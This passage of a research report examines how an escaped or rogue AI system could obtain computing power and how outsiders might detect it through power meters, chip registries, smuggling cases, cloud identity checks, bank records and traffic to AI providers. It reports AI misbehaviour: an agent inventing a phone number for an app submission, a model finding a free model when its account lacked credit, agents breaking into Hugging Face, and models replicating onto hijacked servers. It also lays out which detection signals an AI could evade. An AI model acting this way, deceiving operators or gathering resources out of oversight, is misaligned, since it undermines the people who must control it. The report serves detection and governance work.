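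Many small experiments would be much harder to find. In the main simulations, the building also had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (which adapt an existing model). Together these normally used a tenth of the power going to AI work, and up to four fifths when the main run was at its smallest. These counted as normal activity, so the detector was designed to find something larger. The timing of small experiments is also unrelated, so their power swings partly cancel out. A hundred equal experiments would together produce a swing about a tenth the size of that from a single run using the same total power. Measurements from a probe on each chip might still show that every experiment is training, but those from a meter for the whole building probably would not.

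AI agents doing research are running inference. An agent that reads code and designs an experiment uses the chips in much the same way as one that answers a customer's question, and a classifier trained to separate inference from training would correctly label both as inference. Some other work combines inference and training. For example, when a model learns by trial and error, it generates many attempts before the chips update its internal numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include this kind of training, although it is now an important part of how companies develop models.

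A building's meter could therefore reveal more or less of a self-improvement loop depending partly on how informative small experiments are, which is disputed. If only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, the loop would need large training runs, which a meter could detect. If small experiments are enough, much of the loop could consist of small training runs and inference, with a large run only to train a new leading model.

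Detecting a run at a developer's own site would not show who ordered it or why. The code, the scheduler's records and the agents' messages could show this, but outsiders need the company's cooperation to read them. *Comprehension Audits* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to engaging independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could trace an experiment back to the original request and check whether a person had approved it. Because the records would come from the company's own machines, the evaluators would first need to establish which ones the agents could have changed.

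## Can AI chips be traced from factory to owner?

Analysts can attribute most of the world's AI chips to owners by dividing up sales figures, but they don't track individual chips. The records are best at the factories and get worse with each resale. Smugglers have used gaps in these records to move hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China, and in the largest known case at least 15 months passed before prosecutors charged anyone.

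### A handful of factories

Thousands of suppliers sell electricity and floor space, but very few make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data can move quickly between them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

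Packaging plants and memory makers are better places to count AI chips than the factories that make the processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. An inspector who counted processors would therefore have to exclude many that were not meant for AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, packaging, memory and advanced processors have all been in short supply since 2023, so an unknown customer who wanted a large share would have to take supply from an established one.

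Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from these few plants, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They assess only whether tracking is technically possible, not whether the companies and governments involved would accept it.

China is a partial exception. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Huawei's chips come partly from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so a concealed project in China could use chips that never crossed a border or appeared in an export record. Its supply would be limited, since Chinese companies had bought only about 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

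### Where the records stop

After packaging, a chip usually goes to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds it into a machine with other chips. The server maker sells the machine to a cloud company, or to a distributor who sells it on. Someone then installs it in a data centre. Each firm knows its own customer. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI notes that this can be the server maker. Their accounts therefore may not show who ends up with the chip.

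US rules require exporters to find out who the final user is, but an exporter may have little evidence beyond the buyer's paperwork. In one case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of companies in Thailand to order 750 servers for about $170 million, intending to send them to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes another case in which the buyer was a property firm that had never completed a property deal. A simple check of the customer's business might have caught this. A third case would have been harder to catch because the shipments went to Malaysia or Singapore with papers that appeared valid, and neither destination required a licence at the time.

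Chips can also disappear from the records after delivery. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though possibly none did, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). House Democrats are seeking records about the Megaspeed investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

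Delivered chips may not be running yet simply because installation takes time. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, which implies that about 16 million were running and the other 4 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. An auditor who found that chips from a shipment were not yet running might have to wait months before concluding that something was wrong.

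### How much is accounted for?

Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. This unit measures computing power, so the number of physical chips is different, although Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million, or 78%, to named companies, 1.1 million to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.4 million to "other" owners.

Most of the "other" owners operate openly. They include CoreWeave, a cloud company with 850 megawatts of data centres, and dozens of smaller AI cloud firms, as well as national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, CoreWeave alone could account for about a quarter of the category. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million H100-equivalents would remain unexplained after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.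 A cluster of that size would rival the largest known data centre, so the limit rules out very little. The "other" category presumably also includes most of the chips that smugglers took to China, since Nvidia and its partners sold those to small companies outside China.

The 78% is also uncertain because Epoch AI has to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips. It starts with Nvidia's statement that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending. This is a sensible way to measure the industry, but 10,000 chips could disappear from a large company without changing the result. Even for Google's own chips, which are easy to attribute, the estimate runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those figures is 140 times the size of a 10,000-chip facility.

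The count lists rented chips, including nearly all of those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, under the cloud companies that own them. It doesn't record which country the chips are in.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated, which should make it easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US owners held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But total AI compute is growing much faster than their share. If it has continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, it is now around 60 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of which buyers have acquired since the end of 2025. Losing track of 1% of the total would leave 600,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

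### Smuggling as a test

The best evidence on how well these records reveal covert buying comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. People still found ways to supply Chinese buyers, and investigators and journalists tried to find out how.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000.

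The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the documented cases, reduces their total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and then scales the result up to include unreported smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of all smuggling is reported. Multiplying the documented total by four would give over a million, but the reductions bring the median down to about 530,000.

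The second calculation starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers therefore advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import directly. This gives about 700,000 chips.

The share of smuggling that comes to light matters most for detecting a covert project, and it is an assumption. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and allows anything from 10% to 80%. The market evidence offers some support for a low figure, because if 80% of smuggling came to light, the first calculation would give roughly 170,000, which is below the second calculation's range. However, the two calculations are not fully independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account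 for almost 90% of the documented total.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI modelled its market calculation on the earlier work.

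The smugglers also faced weak enforcement. CNAS estimates that three reported smuggling operations probably earned $140 million in profit, while the US agency responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement. A better-funded agency with better records would presumably catch more. But a concealed project that bought chips for its own use would not need to advertise, so the market evidence would not reveal it.

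Paperwork can reveal purchases far too small to show up in satellite images. The research organisation C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its paper, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes had obtained, often as part of large mixed orders. The buyers had described these purchases in official documents, which a secret project would try to avoid.

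### How long before anyone was charged?

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them to China. The purchases took place in 2024 and 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Department of Justice announced charges against three people in March 2026, 15 to 26 months after the first purchase, depending on when in 2024 the buying began. One of the three pleaded guilty in November, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is at large.

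Authorities moved faster in a smaller case. The Department of Justice says that Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, a year after the shipments began.

These intervals are longer than the detection lag, because officials usually suspect something before they can prove it. The US government had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Supermicro's compliance team had checked on the servers and counted 2,107 of them in August 2025, at least seven months before the charges. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real machines were already gone. They also allege that the participants changed serial numbers before a government inspection that December. Even with the government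 already suspicious, its inspectors still had to establish that the machines they saw were the ones on the invoice.

According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. At Epoch AI's ratio of dollars to computing power for this case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly three facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Court cases also understate the detection lag, because they leave out smugglers who haven't been caught. If only a quarter of smuggling is detected, the lag for most smuggled chips hasn't ended yet. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals, which raises the detection rate. But by then the chips may have been in use for months, and knowing who sold them does not reveal which building they are in.

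Newer cases suggest that the trade continues or continued until recently. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's "central figure". A supplier's records are less useful if the person responsible for them is involved in the smuggling. On 1 October US authorities arrested a Californian businessman over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

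### Registries, location checks and informers

A chip registry would require each owner to report when it acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. A registry would probably need such measures, because smugglers relied on false paperwork in several cases.

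Location checks would make false entries harder to sustain. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

*distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2*

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, since the signal travels both ways, and this rules out mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. CNAS proposes requiring chip owners outside the United States to pass such checks periodically before they can import more chips.

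Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that developers can spread a large training run over many small sites at extra cost. He concludes that current technical countermeasures are insufficient, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and financial investigation would together restore much of the visibility lost when training is spread out. A distributed run also wastes computing power, so it needs more chips and more people to install and maintain them, which makes it easier to notice.

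The first three columns of the table are based on Rahman's ratings.

| Remedy | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Proposed; many chips already in use cannot support the checks |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | A US bill had passed the Senate by May |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Proposed as part of international agreements |

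These ratings are Rahman's judgements and have not been tested in practice. He is probably too optimistic about finance when he writes that private purchases of this size are "easily detectable" in market economies. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion and several private companies, and still took more than a year to reach court. Smaller purchases would attract less attention. At Rahman's price of about $50,000 for an H100 installed in a working cluster, 10,000 of them cost $500 million and 100 cost $5 million, which is an ordinary amount for a business to spend on equipment.

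The largest recent rule change came from the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Transfers within those countries also need one. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction. A second part of the rule covers data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) expects this to hurt companies that train models in places like Malaysia. This part of the rule concerns rented chips, which raise different problems from smuggled ones.

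The licence requirement closes the gap that let exporters ship chips to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence. Officials now see the buyer's name before the chips leave, but they still have to find out whether the buyer is genuine and whether the chips stay where they should.

The whistleblower bill in the table, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report export violations and let them report anonymously. It is modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that pays informers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. Unlike location checks, rewards work for chips that are already in use. They are much less useful against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to contact an American agency.

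Even a complete registry would help little in the inside case, because the chips would already be registered. A government that took over chips from its own companies might not need to buy any, and it could keep the transfer secret if it ran the national registry. Registries would be most useful against a company or state that had to get its chips from abroad.

### Could an AI take delivery by itself?

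An escaped system could order chips by email, but people would have to receive the servers, mount them and connect the cables in a building with enough power and cooling. Some repairs also require a person on site. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days.

The smuggling cases are only indirect evidence about an AI, but they suggest how many people such an operation can involve. The five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed name 14 defendants, and the Taiwanese indictment names nine more people. They included brokers and employees of the manufacturers, and some later cooperated with the authorities. The defendant who pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case must give prosecutors information and testimony on request.

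An AI could hire contractors, or use a data-centre company that installs and houses customers' machines, without these people knowing that their customer was an AI. Whistleblower rewards would have little effect on them, because the work would look ordinary and they would not know there was anything to report. They might become suspicious if nobody from the customer ever visited, though many legitimate customers never do. The AI would still need a legal identity that could sign contracts, and a way to pay.

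So an AI could probably take delivery of chips without anyone knowingly helping it, but it would still need human labour. Each additional firm involved would have its own record of the purchase and its own reasons to ask about the customer. An AI still working inside its developer can get chips much more easily. If it advises the company on what hardware to buy and the company agrees, staff will order, install and repair the chips as part of their normal jobs.

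Buying chips would also be slow for an escaped system, because installation alone can take weeks or months after delivery. Renting chips that a cloud company has already installed is much faster and requires only an account and a means of payment.

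## Would cloud identity checks and payment records reveal an AI buying computing power?

Identity checks and payment records probably wouldn't reveal an AI buyer on their own. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and who pays the bill, but an escaped system that used a real person's or company's name would look much like any other customer. The US rule on rented AI chips that took effect in November 2026 concerns which country a large customer comes from, not whether a human controls the account. Cloud companies check customers more thoroughly as their bills grow, mainly to make sure they get paid.

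### What a check covers

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. A thorough check on a business that wants to rent chips begins with its registered name and address, and the identity of the person opening the account. The cloud company then asks who owns or controls the business, because a shell company's name reveals little. It checks which bank account, card or cryptocurrency wallet the payment will come from, and whether that belongs to the customer. It may also ask what the chips are for, and later compare the answer with how the customer uses them.

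A cloud company can learn a lot about a customer's usage without reading the customer's data. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into total operations. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days come to 720,000 chip-hours, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. The company can also see when and from which network addresses the customer signs in, and how much data enters and leaves.

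These records show how much computing a customer buys but not its purpose, which large customers often prefer not to reveal. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that leading AI laboratories rent whole machines, run their own software on them, and generally give the cloud operator only read-only access. A customer who limits the operator's access is therefore not unusual.

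A more basic limitation is that identity checks establish who is legally responsible for an account, not who decides what it does. Egan and Heim briefly consider a model that spreads like a computer worm and looks for more compute, and they recommend making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That would stop a system with no legal identity, but not one acting through a person or company that has one. Automated behaviour wouldn't reveal the system either, since many people now let AI agents run their cloud accounts.

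### From a proposal to a rule about China

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. They proposed requiring these checks for customers whose total computing passed a threshold. Providers would keep records and report customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The threshold would be high enough to affect only frontier developers, and officials would revise it as training became more efficient. The proposal covered training but not the compute used to run finished models, so it would probably have missed an escaped system that rented only enough chips to run copies of itself.

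In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar purpose. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including their source of payment and network addresses, and to report any who trained very large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order about AI.

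The 2023 order also required developers to report their own largest training runs, with an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had adopted its rule. The repeal removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place. Even without the repeal, the reports would have covered only customers operating at the scale of the leading laboratories, because 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month.

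Export controls were no substitute, because they covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, which reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in another country.

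The rule of 19 November 2026, part of which covers shipments to countries such as Malaysia, narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. "Significant" means above 12 million on the agency's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all the sites a data-centre operator has linked together. Operators that already provided this much to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

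BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on American technology. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, which could incidentally expose a shell company. But a business headquartered in Europe or the United States could rent any number of chips without triggering the rule.

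Two bills in Congress have the same focus on foreign rivals. The Remote Access Security Act would add control over remote access to the export-control statute. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its sponsors still described cloud access as a loophole, so the earlier bill had evidently not closed it.

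The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop or deploy AI systems. Network-security rules in the EU and the UK require cloud companies to protect their services and report serious incidents, but not to identify every customer. China has the broadest identity requirements. Its Cybersecurity Law has required real names for internet access and several other online services since 2017, and Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names.

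| US measure | Whom it covers | Size threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Developers of the largest models | 10^26 FLOP | Repealed in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's 2024 rule | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | None for identity checks; very large models for training reports | Proposed; not adopted before the repeal |
| November 2026 export rule | Data centres serving companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau | About 760 H100s | In force |
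| Cloud Security Act | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | None reported | Introduced in June 2026; reporting would be voluntary |

### A month's rent

Rental prices vary between companies and change quickly. The next table assumes a 720-hour month and a price of $3 per H100 per hour, a round figure close to common prices in 2025. The amounts are proportional to the hourly price.

| H100-equivalents | Rent per day | Rent per month | Computing in a month |
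|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7,200 | $216,000 | 10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 | $72,000 | $2.16 million | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | $720,000 | $21.6 million | 10^25 FLOP |

Renting requires far less money upfront than buying. At Rahman's price of $50,000 per installed H100, buying the chips would cost 23 times their monthly rent.

A small AI company could easily have a bill of $216,000 a month, and many established ones spend over $2 million, so neither amount would surprise a cloud company. Even $21.6 million is modest in a market where, according to Nanos and colleagues, smaller AI cloud companies alone have signed deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the past year.

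A new customer usually can't rent 10,000 linked chips by typing a card number into a website. The provider has to set aside much of a building, so it negotiates a contract, asks for a deposit and checks whether the customer can pay. Its staff would want to know what the business does and who its investors are. A company with no history would find these questions hard to answer, whether or not any law required the provider to ask them. A provider renting out 100 chips has much less to lose, so it has less reason to ask.

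These amounts may rise. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, as AI systems bid for it. At ten times the assumed price, an escaped system would need $2.16 million a month to keep 100 chips, the same amount the table gives for 1,000.

### What banks look for

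The monthly rents are far above the usual thresholds in US banking rules, which have long required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more. One day's rent for 100 chips exceeds the $5,000 and $3,000 thresholds.

A bank still might not alert anyone to an AI's cloud payments. The $10,000 rule is irrelevant because customers don't pay cloud companies in cash. Banks keep the details that accompany a transfer in their own records unless an investigator asks for them. They file a suspicious-transaction report only if a person or an automated system finds the payment suspicious, and it is very ordinary for a technology company to pay a cloud bill. If a payment does raise suspicion, the bank normally has 30 days to file the report, which further delays detection.

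Banks monitor payments for signs of financial crime, not for AIs buying computing power. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law in this area, as a framework against money laundering and terrorist financing (FDIC, 2026). Banks also look for fraud and for payments to people under sanctions. Their systems flag patterns such as money that enters an account and leaves at once, or dealings with a known criminal. An escaped system would therefore be easier to notice by how it earned its money than by how it spent it. If it had stolen the money, the victims might complain and the bank could trace where it went, but if it had sold legitimate services, the bank might find nothing suspicious.

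Cryptocurrency payments are only partly anonymous. Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address. Companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually have to identify their customers. But the ledger doesn't show who controls an address, or whether the controller is human. An intelligence specialist interviewed for Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues' *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warned that analysts could easily read too much into such data when looking for a particular AI agent.

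Recent changes to US financial rules will mostly make it harder to find who is behind a cloud account. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, notes that the administration has eliminated most requirements for companies to report their true owners to the government. Investigators who trace an account to a shell company are now less likely to find its owner in a federal database, so they depend more on what the company's bank knows.

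On 17 November 2026, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, proposed changes to banks' duties. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that these include changes to how often banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts. The FDIC welcomes the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. Banks are unlikely to count an AI renting chips under a company's name among those threats.

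Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for collecting identifying information on international transfers and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency. Lowering the threshold from $3,000 to $250 would have made little difference to the rents in the table, which are all far above $3,000, but it would have given investigators more records of small payments.

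### Could an escaped system pay its way?

METR examined this question in 2024 in its analysis of "rogue replication", in which an AI runs outside anyone's control, earns money and uses it to run more copies of itself. METR considered how such an AI might get income and computing power and how hard it would be to shut down, and found no decisive barrier to it growing to a large scale. The finding is about what future AI systems might do, because those of 2024 could not do all of this themselves.

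Much of what was missing then has since appeared in tests. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *All Compute Is Food* describes experiments by the research organisation Palisade in which openly available models exploited known security flaws to take control of new servers, copied themselves there, and set the copies to do the same. Bollinger and colleagues describe CRUX, an experiment whose organisers, including Princeton University and the UK's AI Security Institute, asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary.

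Two details of that experiment matter for budgets and identity checks. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs tenfold, without anyone suggesting it. It also invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs afterwards. An identity check that accepts whatever the customer types in would be poor protection against such a system. Confirming each detail with an independent source would make the check harder to pass.

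There is also some evidence of why a system might look for resources. Wiblin, a podcaster who summarised METR's 2026 report on rogue deployments, recounts a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model to solve a problem, but the account it had been given was out of credit. Opus noted that the test would score only the answer, so it searched online for a free model and used it. Wiblin considers this kind of shortage the main reason that models in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Finding a free model is far simpler than running a business, but a model can have a reason to do it without wanting power or independence.

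No AI system is known to have done all of this outside a test. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

Critics of the idea doubt that an escaped system could earn enough. Each chip in the table must bring in $3 an hour, about $26,000 a year, before any other costs. A chip that could do a skilled person's work day and night would easily earn that, but thousands of companies could then rent the same chips, run similar models and sell the same work. Competition would lower the price of the work, and demand for chips would raise the rent, as in Patel's argument. An escaped system would have no obvious advantage over these companies, and it would lack their reputation, customers and legal protection. It might do better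 if it was more capable than any model that others could rent, or if it turned to crime, though crime would expose it to the monitoring that banks already do.

A second difficulty is that a system renting chips has to pay every month, whereas one that owns them has to explain only a single purchase. Each bill gives the provider another occasion to look at the account, and a failed payment, a routine review or a complaint from someone the system has contacted can end its access. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage of controlling access to rented chips, because a provider can suspend an account at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

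Someone with genuine papers could, knowingly or not, help an AI pass these checks by opening accounts, answering the provider's questions and appearing on a video call. An escaped AI would need more helpers to rent 10,000 chips than to rent ten, because large contracts involve more meetings, signatures and questions.

An escaped system could still pay for its own computing power despite these difficulties. But they suggest that growing from a few chips to thousands would be much harder than surviving on a few, and that this growth would create most of the opportunities to detect the system.

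### Watching traffic to AI providers

Bollinger and colleagues looked for signs that people outside the AI companies could use to spot an AI operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields including cybersecurity, AI deployment and open-source intelligence (intelligence work using public information). They list 12 traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Most don't involve buying anything. Unexpected copying across servers and organisations' procurement records come closer, but they consider the copying hard to observe without access granted by regulators. They rate round-the-clock activity as low in value, because many harmless programs produce it and an AI could easily imitate human working hours.

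An AI agent that relies on a leading model hosted by another company has to send that model a request at every step of its reasoning, and only a few companies host the best models. Bollinger and colleagues therefore call traffic to these companies the most reliable place to look. They base this judgement on few sources, since the paper's chapter on infrastructure drew on four interviews. One cybersecurity director described monitoring this traffic as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today," but the paper rates its feasibility only as medium.

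One obstacle is that an analyst needs data from network operators or the providers themselves to see which machines are sending requests. Another is that millions of ordinary programs send the same kind of request. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the volume of traffic alone is a poor signal, and that an agent would stand out only through unusual scale or timing. An AI security engineer they interviewed said of automatic searches for unusual behaviour on servers that "we never really succeeded at that." Lists of known threats compiled by people had worked better. Nobody has such a list for escaped AI systems, because no case has been confirmed.

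More seriously, the claim applies only to agents that use someone else's model. The next table compares three ways an escaped system might run. Its costs combine the paper's figures for tokens and for the smallest practical number of chips with the prices used above.

| How the system runs | Approximate cost | Requests to an AI provider? | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a model that a company runs for it | $75 a day for 5 million tokens | Yes | The company running the model |
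| It runs its own copy on rented chips | $17,000 to $35,000 a month for 8 to 16 chips | No | The cloud company |
| It runs its own copy on machines that it or a helper controls | About $400,000 to buy and install 8 chips | No | Whoever has access to the machines |

The first arrangement is cheap. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens. At that rate, $75 a day would buy about ten researchers' daily work. That is $2,250 a month, a hundredth of the rent for 100 chips, so payment records would be almost useless for detecting this arrangement. However, the company running the model might be able to read every request. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers switch off logging and delete stored records, which removes much of this advantage for detection.

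A system in this position could get a lot of research done, but ordinary requests would not let it change the model that answered them. It would still need chips to train an improved version of itself. Traffic to AI providers is therefore least informative about the systems that matter most here, those that have taken their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and are trying to improve them.

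Such a system would send its requests to machines it rents itself. Eight chips are enough for some capable models, according to the cybersecurity director, while others need 72 or more. Renting 72 would cost about $156,000 a month. From outside, the machines would look like those of any company running an openly available model. The cloud company would be the best place to look, but there are many more cloud companies than developers of leading models.

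Even for models that companies run for customers, there may be more places to watch than the paper suggests. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, recently removed 125 access points that had promised not to keep customers' data. These may belong to fewer than 125 companies, since one provider can operate several access points, but someone monitoring only the best-known developers would still miss part of the market.

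Machines outside the cloud are even harder to observe. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an agent running entirely on its operator's own hardware leaves almost no trace visible to outsiders. For now, this hardware limits what the agent can do. One software engineer they interviewed described models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart." That limit will weaken as models become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in two years a model that needs eight data-centre chips today would need about one, which could run in an office and draw less power than a kettle.

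### Smaller cloud companies

Besides the largest providers, dozens of smaller companies, known in the industry as neoclouds, rent out AI chips. Many are young, and they compete partly on how quickly they can provide chips, which gives them a reason to keep identity checks short. However, no systematic comparison shows how their checks differ from those of Amazon or Google.

There is better evidence about their security. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, mostly looking for flaws that were already public. They found basic failures at a number of companies, including outdated software and weak separation between customers who shared equipment. They told the providers, and each flaw was fixed or confirmed as fixed within the 90 days allowed. But new breaches followed at other firms that host AI, and by the end of November *Cybersecurity Monday*'s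 list of them included Lightning AI and Fireworks.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned in 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. He wrote that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them. MindStudio connects the warning to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

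Sutskever predicted such a takeover but offered no evidence that one has happened. If he is right, know-your-customer rules would not help detect it, because a system that hijacks a cloud company's chips never applies for an account or pays a bill. Detection would then depend on the chips' owner or the customer noticing work that neither had ordered.

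## How were past cases of unauthorised computer use discovered?

People discovered most cases through ordinary security alarms, a crashed server or unpaid bills, not by looking for an AI acquiring resources. They also misread the first signs. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's staff saw warnings weeks before they understood what their agents were doing.

### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

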